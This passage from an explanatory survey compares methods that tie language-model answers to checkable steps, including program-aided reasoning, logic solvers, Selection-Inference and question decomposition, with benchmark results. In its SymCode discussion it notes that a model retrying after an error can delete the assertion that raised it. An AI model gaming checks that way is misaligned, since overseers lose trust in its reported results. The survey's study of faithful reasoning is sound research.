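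When Chen and colleagues gave the model no examples, it sometimes put its reasoning in comments instead of in the program. They made the model less likely to write `#`, which starts a comment in Python, and accuracy improved a great deal. This discourages reasoning in comments, but the model can still write a program that just states the answer as a constant.

Most programs fall somewhere between these two and a full calculation. In one of PAL's examples, the question is how many vegetables somebody has, given a list that includes potatoes, a cabbage, tables and fridges. The program lists only the vegetables and adds up their quantities. The model decided what counts as a vegetable before the program ran, so the program records the decision but doesn't show how the model made it. The apple program likewise compares two densities correctly, but the densities come from the model's memory.

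One can detect a hard-coded answer by changing a number in the question, making the same change in the program and checking whether the output is still right. Pasupat and Liang's altered tables worked similarly. Gao and colleagues in effect ran this test on PAL's programs when they built GSM-HARD, since a program that consists of `answer = 8` contains no number from the question to replace.

Indirect evidence also suggests that Codex rarely wrote constants. Without an interpreter, it solved only about a fifth of GSM8K problems even after writing the program, so it could not have known most of the answers that PAL got right. Newer models that reason at length before they write anything lack this accidental safeguard. Amonkar and colleagues found that these models often solve at least part of the problem first.

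### When a model simulates the execution

An interpreter can run only code that somebody has fully defined. Suppose a program counts the sarcastic sentences in a film review. The loop and the count are easy to write in Python, but Python has no `is_sarcastic` function. *Chain of Code* (2023) addresses tasks like this with an "LMulator", which uses a language model to simulate running code. The model can supply the value that `is_sarcastic` would return for each sentence.

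This makes programs useful for questions that mix calculation with judgement or general knowledge. But the result of a simulated step doesn't follow from the code alone, which is true whenever a language model executes the steps. The program also doesn't show why the model called one sentence sarcastic and another sincere.

*FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) goes further and uses no interpreter to answer questions. One of its questions is whether all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good, which is hard to state as strict rules. The model first writes a plan, then a program in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. It then writes out the search that Prolog would perform, following the pattern of real Prolog runs in its prompt, and gives an answer. The program doesn't have to be valid, though at least half of the programs ran even when the model had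 no special training in code.

At the last stage, the model can see the question, the plan, the program and the simulated search. In the earlier notation, this is P(a | q, z), as in a chain of thought. The model may follow its search or ignore it, so FLARE doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the stated steps. Instead, for each program that runs, Arakelyan and colleagues compare the simulated search with Prolog's actual search, line by line, and score how much of the text matches. They also flag facts in the program that the simulated search never uses, and facts in the simulated search that aren't in the program. They treat the�latter as possible hallucinations, unless they result from a calculation, such as the 11 in 5 + 6 = 11.

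Models with higher scores on this measure also tended to be more accurate. But the score shows how well a model imitates Prolog, not whether its final answer depends on the imitation. Testing that would require altering the search and seeing whether the answer changed.

On StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 scored 65.5% with FLARE, 51.5% with Faithful CoT and 51.7% with a chain of thought. The GSM8K scores were closer, at 82.1% with FLARE, 75.8% with Faithful CoT and 79.8% with a chain of thought. The results for smaller models are harder to interpret. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.7% on GSM8K with FLARE, 85.2% with a chain of thought and 0% with Faithful CoT. Arakelyan and colleagues say Faithful CoT needs models specialized in code. Programs that wouldn't run, or output in the wrong format, seem a more likely cause of a zero on school arithmetic than bad reasoning. Formatting problems may have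 affected the chain-of-thought baseline too, since one model scored 21.3% with it on StrategyQA, where guessing would score about 50%.

### Assertions and contracts

Later systems keep the interpreter and add checks to the program. *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) asks a model to solve competition problems with a single Python script that uses SymPy. The script must define its unknowns with suitable restrictions (a length has to be positive, for instance), substitute its solutions back into the original equations, and discard any that fail. It should also contain assertions, which are conditions that stop the program if they are false. In an extended version, SymCode+, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to two or three attempts.

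With GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, SymCode+ solved 80% of OlympiadBench, a set of mathematical olympiad problems, and 65% of recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. These scores were nearly 12 and 13 percentage points above the best method that reasoned in prose. The gains were largest with models good at writing code.

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues seem to overstate how far their method departs from PAL, which they describe as using code as a calculator for intermediate steps. PAL also runs a complete program and returns its output, and Chen and colleagues were already using SymPy in 2022. The checking and the retries are new. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues left PAL out of their main comparison because early tests suggested it did poorly when the answer was a formula rather than a number, so their results don't show how much the checks contribute.

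An assertion can catch an algebra mistake or a negative length. It is much less likely to catch a misreading of the problem, because the same model writes both the solution and the test. In the bakery problem, a model that wrongly subtracts the returned loaves could assert that the result is positive, and 62 would pass. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues warn that a script may run without errors because its assertions are weak or are never executed. Retrying adds another risk, since the model can remove an error by deleting the assertion that raised it. SymCode also has the model write its step-by-step reasoning in comments, which Chen and colleagues had tried to prevent. The comments make the script easier to read, but the interpreter still skips them.

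*Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of checks to programs that combine ordinary code with calls to models. Its system is for tool calls, in which a language model sends a request to other software and has to fill in the details correctly. The system assembles programs from a library of symbolic and neural steps. Each step has a contract that specifies what its output must satisfy, and the system checks the contracts when it designs the program and enforces them when the program runs. A contract that requires a valid date, for example, would reject "sometime next week" but accept a valid date that was wrong.

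Bhat and colleagues therefore assure symbolic and learned steps differently. The symbolic steps are correct by construction, while the learned steps are backed by contracts and by tests of how often they work. *Chain of Code* and FLARE also mix code with a model's judgement, but Forethought explicitly marks where the guarantee of correctness ends.

Across four sets of tool-calling tests, Forethought improved accuracy by a median of 32% over prompting the same model directly. It also had the highest overall accuracy, though its lead over a frontier model was small enough to be noise from a single run. Most of the gain disappeared when Bhat and colleagues removed the contracts and the layer that controls the steps, so breaking a task into steps was not enough by itself to produce the improvement.

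## Logic problems handed to a solver

A Python program has to list its calculations in the order in which Python will carry them out, so the model must work out that order first. Suppose two numbers add up to 3, the first is 1 larger than the second, and the question asks for the first number minus 2. A program could look like this:

```
x = (3 + 1) / 2
answer = x - 2
```

The first line is correct, but the problem doesn't tell anyone to add 3 and 1 and halve the result. The model did that algebra before it wrote the line. A specification only restates the problem and leaves the algebra to a solver:

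```
x + y == 3
x - y == 1
solve(x - 2)
```

The solver finds that x is 2 and y is 1, so the answer is 0. The equations come from *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which divides the work into parsing (representing the problem), planning (choosing the steps) and execution. In PAL, the model parses and plans, and Python executes, whereas in SatLM the model only parses. This also lets a reader compare each line of the specification with a sentence in the problem.

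Write Φ for the stated constraints, V for their variables and Q for the quantity in question. An answer a follows from the specification if

∀V. (Φ ⇒ Q = a)

In words, Q has the value a in every case that satisfies all the constraints.

### Three premises and three verdicts

Puzzles about people and things usually need first-order logic, a formal language for stating which objects have which properties and relations. In this notation ∀x means "for every x", ∧ "and", ¬ "not", → "if … then" and ↔ "if and only if". *Logic-LM* includes a puzzle about television habits that GPT-4 translated. Three of its premises, lightly reworded, are:

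| English | Logic |
|---|---|
| If a Netflix show is popular, Karen binge-watches it. | ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x)) |
| Karen downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. | ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x)) |
| "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show that Karen does not download. | NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror) |

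If "Black Mirror" were popular, Karen would binge-watch it and therefore download it, which contradicts the third premise. The claim that it is popular is therefore False. Prover9, a theorem prover that several of these systems use, puts the formulas into a standard form and then also searches for a contradiction.

A solver returns True if the conclusion follows from the premises, False if its opposite follows, and Uncertain if neither does. "Karen does not binge-watch Black Mirror" is True. "Karen shares Black Mirror with Lisa" is Uncertain, because none of these premises is about sharing.

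GPT-4's second formula is slightly stronger than the English, since it implies that Karen downloads nothing except Netflix shows. That makes no difference here, but if another premise were that she downloaded a podcast, Prover9 would derive that the podcast was a Netflix show.

Other puzzles involve finding an arrangement. The model can write these as constraint satisfaction problems by listing the variables, their possible values and the restrictions on them. For five books on a shelf, each book gets a position from 1 to 5, and "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes `blue_book > yellow_book`. A satisfiability solver determines whether any values make all the formulas true at once. To find which intern cannot go to Tuscany, one can add each option to the constraints in turn and look for the one that leaves no solution.

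### Formulation, repair and fallback in Logic-LM

*Logic-LM* uses four kinds of specification, each with its own solver, and its designers chose in advance which kind each dataset would get. The prompt explains the grammar and gives a few examples, with most formulas next to the English they translate. These are the results with GPT-4, before any repairs:

| Dataset | Solver | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Specifications that ran | Accuracy when they ran |
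|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial deduction puzzles) | Pyke | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter (artificial facts and rules) | Pyke | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO (puzzles written by experts) | Prover9 | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | python-constraint | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | Z3 | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

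The paper's headline gains, averaged over three models and five datasets, are relative improvements of 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over chains of thought, or about 17 and 7 percentage points. On ProofWriter, the lead over chains of thought grew from 7.1% on questions that needed no inference to 39.4% on those that needed the most inference steps, as one would expect if the solver carries out the long derivations.

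PrOntoQA is the exception, because every specification ran but about one answer in six was wrong, while GPT-4's chains of thought were almost always right. The solver presumably worked correctly from mistranslated problems.

When a specification doesn't run, Logic-LM can try to repair it. One faulty formula was `Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9`, where y is undefined. The model receives the faulty specification, the solver's error message and some examples of common errors with their corrections. It revises the specification until it runs, up to a set number of attempts. On FOLIO, this raised the share of GPT-4's specifications that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, and of GPT-3.5's from 66.7% to 84.3%. Accuracy among those that ran hardly changed for GPT-4 (80.4% before, 79.9% after) and rose a little for GPT-3.5 (61.8% to 64.3%). The solver gives no error message when a specification runs but misstates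 the problem, for example by confusing "above" with "below".

When the model repairs a specification, the answer still follows from the final version. The model makes revisions only after an error, so it has no chance to reject a verdict.

The fallback does weaken it. If no specification runs, Logic-LM answers with an ordinary chain of thought, and that answer isn't bound to any steps. On AR-LSAT this happened for about two thirds of the questions. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average of the two methods:

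43.0% = 0.326 × 60.0% + 0.674 × 34.8%

The last figure, which can be calculated from the others, is the accuracy of the fallback answers. It is almost the same as GPT-4's accuracy with chains of thought on the whole test. GPT-4 got about 99 of the 230 questions right, but only about 45 of those answers came from the solver. With GPT-3.5, only 11.3% of the specifications ran, so nearly nine in ten answers came from chains of thought.

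*Logic-LM* reports how many specifications ran, which makes this calculation possible. Without that number, a reader could mistakenly credit the solver with all 99 correct answers. A user with a single answer also needs to know whether that answer came from the solver.

### Ten translations and a vote

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has no fallback for failures. The model translates each puzzle into first-order logic ten times, and Prover9 evaluates every translation. The system discards translations with syntax errors and returns the most common verdict among the rest. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, about 2% of predictions ended in an error and had no verdict.

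With LINC, GPT-3.5 scored 96.4% on ProofWriter and GPT-4 scored 98.3%, 26 points higher than GPT-4 with a chain of thought. StarCoder+, an open model with only 15.5 billion parameters, used LINC to beat GPT-4's chain-of-thought score by 10 points. The results were weaker on FOLIO, which uses more natural English. StarCoder+ rose from 41.8% to 56.0% with LINC, but GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with a chain of thought, a difference that was not statistically significant.

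GPT-4 also made different mistakes on FOLIO with LINC than with chains of thought. LINC answered "Uncertain" for 57% of the questions, compared with 41% for chains of thought. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81%, but it correctly identified only 60% of the True and False cases, compared with 75%. Olausson and colleagues explain that translations often lose information but rarely add false information. In one example, the premises say that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The translation leaves out that Harry is a person, so Prover9 cannot conclude that he gained knowledge.

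In first-order logic, removing a premise never makes a new conclusion provable, so omitting one can change an answer from True or False to Uncertain, but not from True to False.

Voting doesn't always correct such omissions. If several translations each leave out a different necessary fact, the solver returns Uncertain for all of them, and they may outvote a complete translation. Voting also weakens the connection between the steps and the answer, as it did in PAL.

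Olausson and colleagues also had the models write the formulas and then give the verdict themselves, which did not appear to improve on answering directly. They measured how often two methods made the same mistake, as a share of the questions on which at least one was wrong. For GPT-4 on FOLIO, this share was 0.52 to 0.56 for every pair of methods without a solver, but 0.14 to 0.22 between LINC and any other method. GPT-4 therefore made much the same mistakes whether or not it wrote formulas, but different ones when a solver computed the answer from them.

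In one chain of thought, GPT-4 made a mistake that Prover9 would not make. Asked whether platypuses are reptiles, GPT-4 wrote that the premises contained no evidence for this, which calls for "Uncertain", but then concluded that the statement was false.

### Specifications with no answer or several

SatLM uses Z3, a solver that can handle logic together with arithmetic, for all its tasks. With Codex, it scored 69.4% on GSM-Sys, a subset of GSM8K whose problems need a system of equations, while Python programs scored 43.4%. On GSM8K as a whole, it scored 71.8%, slightly below the 72.7% for Python programs, probably because many school problems already describe the calculation in the right order.

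Ye and colleagues tested how much of this gain depends on Z3. Codex's accuracy on GSM-Sys was 26.6% when it had to state the answer directly after writing the specification, and 54.5% when it worked through the specification in prose, compared with 46.5% for an ordinary chain of thought. Writing the specification first seems to help a model that then works the problem out in prose, but using the solver adds another 15 points.

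A solver can also detect problems that Python cannot. The constraints `x = y + 1` and `y = x + 1` contradict each other, so no values satisfy both. Under the formula given earlier, every answer would then follow, because anything follows from a contradiction. The constraints `x = y + 1` and `x > 0` have many solutions, so they don't determine a single answer. SatLM abstains in both cases, as it does after a syntax error or a timeout.

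| Problems | Answered by programs | Answered by SatLM | Programs right when they answered | SatLM right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Sys | 95.8% | 90.0% | 45.2% | 77.1% |
| GSM8K | 98.4% | 93.0% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| Family relationships (CLUTRR) | 79.9% | 76.0% | 73.7% | 89.9% |

The main accuracy figures count every refusal as a wrong answer, so they understate how reliable SatLM's answers are when it gives one. But a consistent specification with exactly one solution can still describe the wrong problem. On GSM-Sys, SatLM gave a wrong answer to about a fifth of all questions.

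Codex also supplied facts from memory while it translated, such as the densities in the apple program. For some puzzles in BoardgameQA, another of the datasets, it had to add that red is a primary colour, which isn't in the text.

### Letting the model choose the solver

*Logic-LM* and SatLM rely on people to decide how to represent each type of problem. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose among four solvers. On a mixture of five datasets, GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98.0% of the time and answered 92.1% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 29.0% with randomly assigned solvers.

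Choosing the right solver did not ensure a correct answer. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, chose correctly even more often (99.3%) but answered only 73.4% of the questions correctly, mostly because it wrote specifications that the solvers could not read. Even GPT-4o did worse on FOLIO with a solver (69.1%) than when it answered directly with a hint about the type of reasoning (76.0%). A language model also converts the solver's output into the final answer, and Xu and colleagues list mistakes in this conversion as a possible cause of error.

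### Tax law as a logic program

Mistakes on most of these puzzles have no consequences outside the test. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) assigned a monetary cost to mistakes. They used 100 cases from SARA, a dataset of questions about how much US tax a person owes under nine sections of the federal tax code. SARA's creators had edited those sections to be self-contained and unambiguous, and had translated them and all the cases into Prolog by hand.

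The study compares three methods. In the first, the model reads the law and the case and calculates the tax itself. In the second, it writes a Prolog program containing both the relevant rules and the facts of the case. In the third, the solver loads the handmade translation of the law, and the model translates only the facts, describing them as events, such as a payment or a marriage, with the terms used in the handmade rules. To show the model how to use those terms, the prompt includes the five most similar cases with their Prolog translations. Prolog then works backward from the question of what the person owes, through the rules that determine the amount, to the facts.

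The system declines to answer if the program fails, produces output in the wrong format or runs for more than ten seconds. Some versions also decline unless two independent attempts agree. When one attempt is a program and the other a direct calculation, the system uses the direct calculation only to check the program's answer. Whenever it declines, the system refers the taxpayer to a professional instead of falling back on a chain of thought.

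Jurayj and colleagues assign these costs:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tax too high | The whole excess |
| Tax too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the true amount | 20% of the shortfall |
| Tax too low by less than that | $0 |
| System declines | $270, the average American's cost of filing |

Suppose somebody owes $20,000. An answer of $24,000 costs $4,000, an answer of $12,000 costs $1,600, and an answer of $16,000 costs nothing. The average cost over all cases is the lowest price a company could charge for the service and still cover its users' losses, ignoring the cost of running the model. Always declining would cost $270 per case.

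| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, writes law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, writes law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1, two direct attempts agree | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94.20 |
| GPT-4.1, handmade law | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-5, handmade law | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
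| GPT-5, handmade law, two attempts agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, writing a program increased the number of correct answers and greatly reduced the cost. For GPT-5, it produced fewer correct answers but nearly halved the number of wrong ones, and referring a case to a professional costs less than making a large mistake. Some of the savings therefore come from declining to answer, which doesn't require a solver. With DeepSeek-R1, the cost per case was $94.20 when two direct calculations had to agree and $249.64 with a single Prolog program.

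The lowest average cost, $15.78 per case, needs careful reading because a few large mistakes can determine an average over 100 cases. Five refusals at $270 each account for $13.50 of the $15.78, so the nine wrong answers cost only about $228 in total. GPT-4.1 had almost the same numbers of refusals and wrong answers, but its eight wrong answers cost more than $23,000. The study's margin of error for GPT-4.1 was $342, more than the estimate. The cost formula also assigns no cost to many underpayments, though a taxpayer might still have to pay the missing tax later.

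The handwritten Prolog version of the law helped ordinary chat models most. DeepSeek-V3 got 78 cases right with it, compared with 40 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on the same base. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training for long reasoning may teach a model to imitate the steps Prolog would carry out, when the task is only to translate the facts into code.

When a model translates the statutes itself, an auditor has to check its version of the law again for every taxpayer. If people write one translation by hand for all cases, experts can check it once, and the auditor only has to compare the facts in the program with the taxpayer's records. But someone has to write that translation first, and real statutes are longer and less tidy than SARA's nine edited sections.

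## Alternating selection of facts and inference from them

A solver can use only facts and rules that somebody has translated into its language. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) leaves the facts in English and has a language model draw the conclusions. To make the answer depend on the written steps, it restricts the model's input when the model is drawing those conclusions.

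"Selection-Inference: Exploiting Large Language Models for Interpretable Logical Reasoning" first reports tests of language models on 50 reasoning tasks. The models were fairly good at single inferences, but did badly when a question needed several in a row or included irrelevant facts. Even a model with 280 billion parameters averaged only 13.6% above chance on the multiple-choice logic tasks. The paper's system therefore has the model make one small inference at a time.

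### Two cycles, call by call

Each cycle calls the model twice. In the selection call, the model receives the question and the context (the facts and rules supplied with the question) and picks a few sentences from the context. In the inference call, it receives only those sentences, plus some worked examples from other problems, and writes one new sentence. The system adds that sentence to the context and starts the next cycle.

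In one example, the system has to decide whether a squirrel is kind. The context includes the fact that the cow chases the squirrel and two rules: if something chases the squirrel, then the squirrel is big, and big things are not kind.

| Call | Sees | Does not see | Writes or picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection 1 | The question and the whole context | – | The rule about chasing, and the fact about the cow |
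| Inference 1 | Those two sentences | The question and the rest of the context | The squirrel is big |
| Selection 2 | The question and the context, which now includes "the squirrel is big" | – | The rule about big things, and the new fact |
| Inference 2 | Those two sentences | The question, the rest of the context and the first cycle | The squirrel is not kind |

The last inference contradicts the statement that the squirrel is kind, so the answer is False. Neither inference call's input indicated that the question was about kindness.

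Write C_k for the context at cycle k, s_k for the selection and i_k for the inference. The probability of a whole series of steps is then

P(steps | q, C_0) = Π_k P(s_k | q, C_k) · P(i_k | s_k)

where C_{k+1} is C_k with i_k added. The question q appears only in the factor for selection. With a solver, the factor for inference would always be 0 or 1.

The model often made up facts when it could write freely in the selection call. Creswell and colleagues therefore had it score every sentence in the context by how likely that sentence was to come next. The system copies the highest-scoring sentence, then scores them all again for the next pick. This prevents invented facts, but the model can still favor true facts that point towards one answer.

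### Results with Gopher models

The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Gopher family, with five examples in each prompt and no further training. Five of the ten tasks came from bAbI, a set of very simple puzzles about people moving around a house or the traits of animals. The other five came from ProofWriter and needed up to five steps. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly.

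| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75% | – |

The small model did better with Selection-Inference than a model 40 times its size did with a chain of thought. The 2.94% score is weak evidence about reasoning, because the same model scored 57.31% when it only had to rate the possible answers. The comparison with chains of thought is fairer, since both methods used the same worked examples.

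The ProofWriter tests still helped Selection-Inference in two ways. The system had no way to decide when to stop, so Creswell and colleagues ran it for the number of steps each problem needed. They also counted a statement as False whenever the system failed to derive it, so a failed derivation could count as a correct answer.

The system solved every problem in bAbI's deduction task. On ProofWriter, it clearly beat the other methods on problems that needed at most one step, but its lead shrank as the proofs got longer. Most failures seemed to come from selection. Selection also appeared harder to learn when separate models were trained for selection and inference. The inference model exceeded 99% accuracy after 300 training steps, while the selection model trained for 40,000 and still did worse on longer proofs. Choosing the first facts for a long proof requires planning, whereas the inference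 model only has to combine the facts it receives. The trained models raised accuracy on ProofWriter from 57.93% to 78.95%.

### Labels, a halter and a search

Creswell and Shanahan built the successor from language models with 7 billion parameters, each trained for its own job. The selection model no longer scores sentences. It writes only their labels, such as "sent 4", and ordinary code replaces each label with the sentence it stands for. (The trained version of the original system already worked this way.)

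A model called the halter controls when the system stops. On science questions, it uses the question and the latest inference to determine whether the question can now be answered. If so, a second call, which doesn't include the question, picks the answer choice closest to that inference. If the system reaches its cycle limit without an answer, it returns "Unknown".

The selection model may pick different sentences on different attempts, so one question can lead to many chains of steps, which Creswell and Shanahan call traces. Another model, the value function, estimates the probability that the newest step in an unfinished trace is correct, given the context and the question. The system keeps the best B traces, generates P possible next steps for each, and keeps the best B of the resulting B × P traces. To produce incorrect steps for training, the researchers replaced one supporting sentence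 with a random one. They counted a step as correct only if it was logically valid and belonged to the shortest proof.

Every trace is connected in Creswell and Shanahan's sense, provided the selection model writes the labels in the right format, because a label can refer only to a sentence in the context or to an earlier inference. Whether a trace is also valid depends on the inference model.

### Accuracy and use of the context

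Creswell and Shanahan tested the system on ProofWriter and on EntailmentBankQA, a set of school science questions that come with the facts needed to answer them. A harder version of EntailmentBankQA adds irrelevant facts. The table compares the system with models that write the whole proof in one go. Its last column gives the share of questions in the harder version on which each system invented facts.

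| System | ProofWriter | ProofWriter, five steps | Science | Harder science | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof and answer in one go | 65.4% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% | 60% |
| Whole proof in one go, with halter and search | 85.4% | 56.8% | 82.9% | 76.2% | 40% |
| Selection-Inference with halter | 78.3% | 38.4% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 0% |
| Selection-Inference with halter and search | 88.1% | 63.4% | 83.2% | 72.9% | 0% |

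Much of the accuracy came from the search. Without it, Selection-Inference scored slightly lower on ProofWriter than a model that wrote the whole proof at once and used the same halter (79.9%). On the harder science questions, the whole-proof model invented many facts but was still more accurate than Selection-Inference, even when Selection-Inference used the search. An invented fact may well be true, since language models learn a good deal of school science in training, but a reader who trusted the context would have no warning that the fact came from elsewhere.

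The researchers also tested whether the systems needed the context by replacing each science question's context with one from another question. Selection-Inference then got 9.4% right, compared with 30.0% for the model that wrote its proof and answer together. Selection-Inference therefore relied much more on the facts it was given.

Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts from ProofWriter problems but kept the rules that each proof needed, so no valid proof was possible. The model that wrote everything at once still scored 61.2%, only about four points lower than with the facts. Selection-Inference fell by 48.8 points to 29.5%, which they take as evidence that it used its trace.

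The same figures also show a weakness. Selection-Inference declined to answer 69.7% of the questions and got nearly all of the other 30% or so right, where guessing would have got half. This is probably because the inference model received a rule without the facts that satisfied it and wrote down the rule's conclusion anyway. Those conclusions were true because the context contained only rules that the real proof used.

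### A language model in place of a solver

Some of the published traces contain the same mistake. In one, the selection consists of the rule that anyone who is red and kind is smart, and the fact that Gary is kind, which appears twice. The inference model concludes that Gary is smart, although a solver would derive nothing from the same selection. The conclusion is true, but proving it takes several more steps to establish that Gary is red.

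The value function ranked this trace among the five worst, but its rankings were unreliable. The other four in that group matched the reference proofs exactly, while three of the ten traces it ranked highest contained a step that did not follow, although all three ended in the right answer. In one of those three, the rule requires the same animal to be green and to need the mouse. The inference model applies it even though the selected facts are that the dog is green and that the bald eagle needs the mouse.

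Creswell and Shanahan report that the inference model was right at least 99.9% of the time on ProofWriter when given correct selections. Its training examples were also correct steps, so none of them included a selection from which nothing follows. The model could have reached that accuracy by copying each rule's conclusion without checking whether its conditions were met.

On science questions, the model's own knowledge can also affect the answer unnoticed. One question is about what kind of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator, and the choices include "moist and warm" and "dry and warm". The last inference is only that the air would be warm, but the halter picks "moist and warm", which is correct. The fact that ocean air is humid is in the context, but the halter had not received that sentence. The choice presumably came from the model's own knowledge that air over an ocean is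 moist.

This use of background knowledge is also an advantage over a solver. LINC could not conclude that Harry had gained knowledge from *Walden* because the translation left out that Harry was a person. A language model would probably make the inference anyway. Selection-Inference can also generalize from examples. In one bAbI puzzle, it infers that lions are often white from the facts that Brian is a lion and is white, and can then guess the color of another lion. That generalization is not valid in first-order logic, and a reader has to judge whether one white lion is enough evidence for it.

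### Later systems

In *LAMBADA*, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Selection-Inference with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and found that it often repeated inferences. When it wrongly answered "Unknown" on five-step ProofWriter problems, only 29% of its attempts contained five different inferences, and 7% contained the same inference five times. Later inferences also failed more often, because each new sentence made the context larger and the right combination harder to find.

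LAMBADA works backwards from the goal. To prove that Eric is nice, it looks for a rule that concludes that someone is nice, turns the rule's conditions into subgoals, and tries to prove each of them. On five-step ProofWriter problems, its accuracy was, in relative terms, 56% higher than Selection-Inference's and 44% higher than chain of thought's, so Selection-Inference did worse than chain of thought. LAMBADA also used 11.8 times fewer calls than Selection-Inference. Its modules are given the goal, but a fixed algorithm combines their results into a verdict.

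However, final accuracy overstated how often chains of thought were sound. Kazemi and colleagues read 50 chains that had reached the right answer and found that only 28% contained a correct proof. They argue that modular systems such as Selection-Inference avoid such shortcuts, though the ProofWriter test without facts suggests they don't avoid all of them.

In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models on five sets of logic problems. They checked the proofs by hand and counted one as correct only if every step leading to the conclusion was valid.

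| Model | Chain of thought | Selection-Inference | LogicTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.2% | 55.8% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 70.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 73.6% | 70.6% | 93.2% |

Selection-Inference had lost its advantage over chains of thought with the two stronger models. He and Roy attribute its failures partly to each cycle starting again from the whole context instead of building on the last conclusion. LogicTree starts from one fact, finds the rules that the fact might satisfy, and passes the fact and a single rule to a separate call that tries to derive something. If that call reports that a condition is missing, another call searches the known facts for it. In Gary's case, the search would be for the fact that he is red. This procedure takes more steps, an average of 23.5 per ProofWriter problem with GPT-4o.

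Other researchers kept only part of the design. Viteri and colleagues dropped the selection of facts and trained the model to write reasoning from which it could later answer without seeing the question. This raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, from 36.1% to 79.9%. *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge* (2026) restricts where facts come from. Its planner writes abstract steps and a list of facts to look up, and external tools find those facts.

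Another approach is to let a model reason freely and check its steps afterwards. *GRACE* (2026) tests how well models can check steps. It scores errors in using the context separately from errors in inference, a distinction much like the one between connected and valid traces. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, reached an average F1 score of 77.5 at finding faulty steps. A checker at that level will miss some invented facts, whereas a system that can select facts only by label cannot select an invented one.

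The experiments suggest several reasons why this approach spread less than code execution. PAL needs one model call and one interpreter run, while five cycles of Selection-Inference take ten model calls, not counting any for halting or search. The successor to Selection-Inference also needs worked proofs for training. Selection-Inference, LAMBADA and LogicTree all require the relevant facts and rules to be supplied in advance, which rarely happens outside a test. An interpreter also does arithmetic that language models of the time often got wrong, whereas the inference call uses the same kind of model that writes a chain of thought, so it had less to add as those models improved.

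## Answering from independently answered subquestions

If a user asks whether one band formed before another and provides no text, Selection-Inference has no facts to select, and the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The model can still divide the work through factored decomposition, in which it writes a subquestion about each band and answers each one in a separate call that contains only that subquestion.

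The idea was first meant for people, and in 2018 the non-profit research organization Ought was studying it under the name factored cognition. Each participant had a short time, perhaps 15 minutes, to work on one question. They could pass subquestions to other participants, who saw only the subquestion they were given. Nobody could build up a private understanding of the whole problem, so anything one person contributed to another's work had to be written down. Ought wanted to train models to imitate this work, hoping that a bad result could then come only from steps that people had endorsed.

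It was unclear how much thinking can be divided this way. One hard case was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has already solved many easier problems and learned concepts along the way, which someone starting fresh can't do in 15 minutes.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) expected that answering subquestions in separate calls would also keep biases out of a language model's reasoning. If a user hints at an answer, a call that receives only a subquestion can't respond to the hint unless the subquestion repeats it.

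### From question to subquestions and back

One worked example in the prompt asks for the maiden name of the wife of the player who holds the NBA scoring record. The choices are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor.

| Call | Sees | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The question and choices | 1. Which player holds the record? 2. Who is the wife of [answer 1]? 3. What is the maiden name of [answer 2]? |
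| Answering | Subquestion 1 | LeBron James |
| Updating | The question, choices, list and answer 1 | 2. Who is the wife of LeBron James? 3. What is the maiden name of [answer 2]? |
| Answering | Subquestion 2 | Savannah James |
| Updating | The same, with answer 2 | 3. What is the maiden name of Savannah James? |
| Answering | Subquestion 3 | Brinson |
| Recomposition | The question, choices, and all subquestions with their answers | Brinson |

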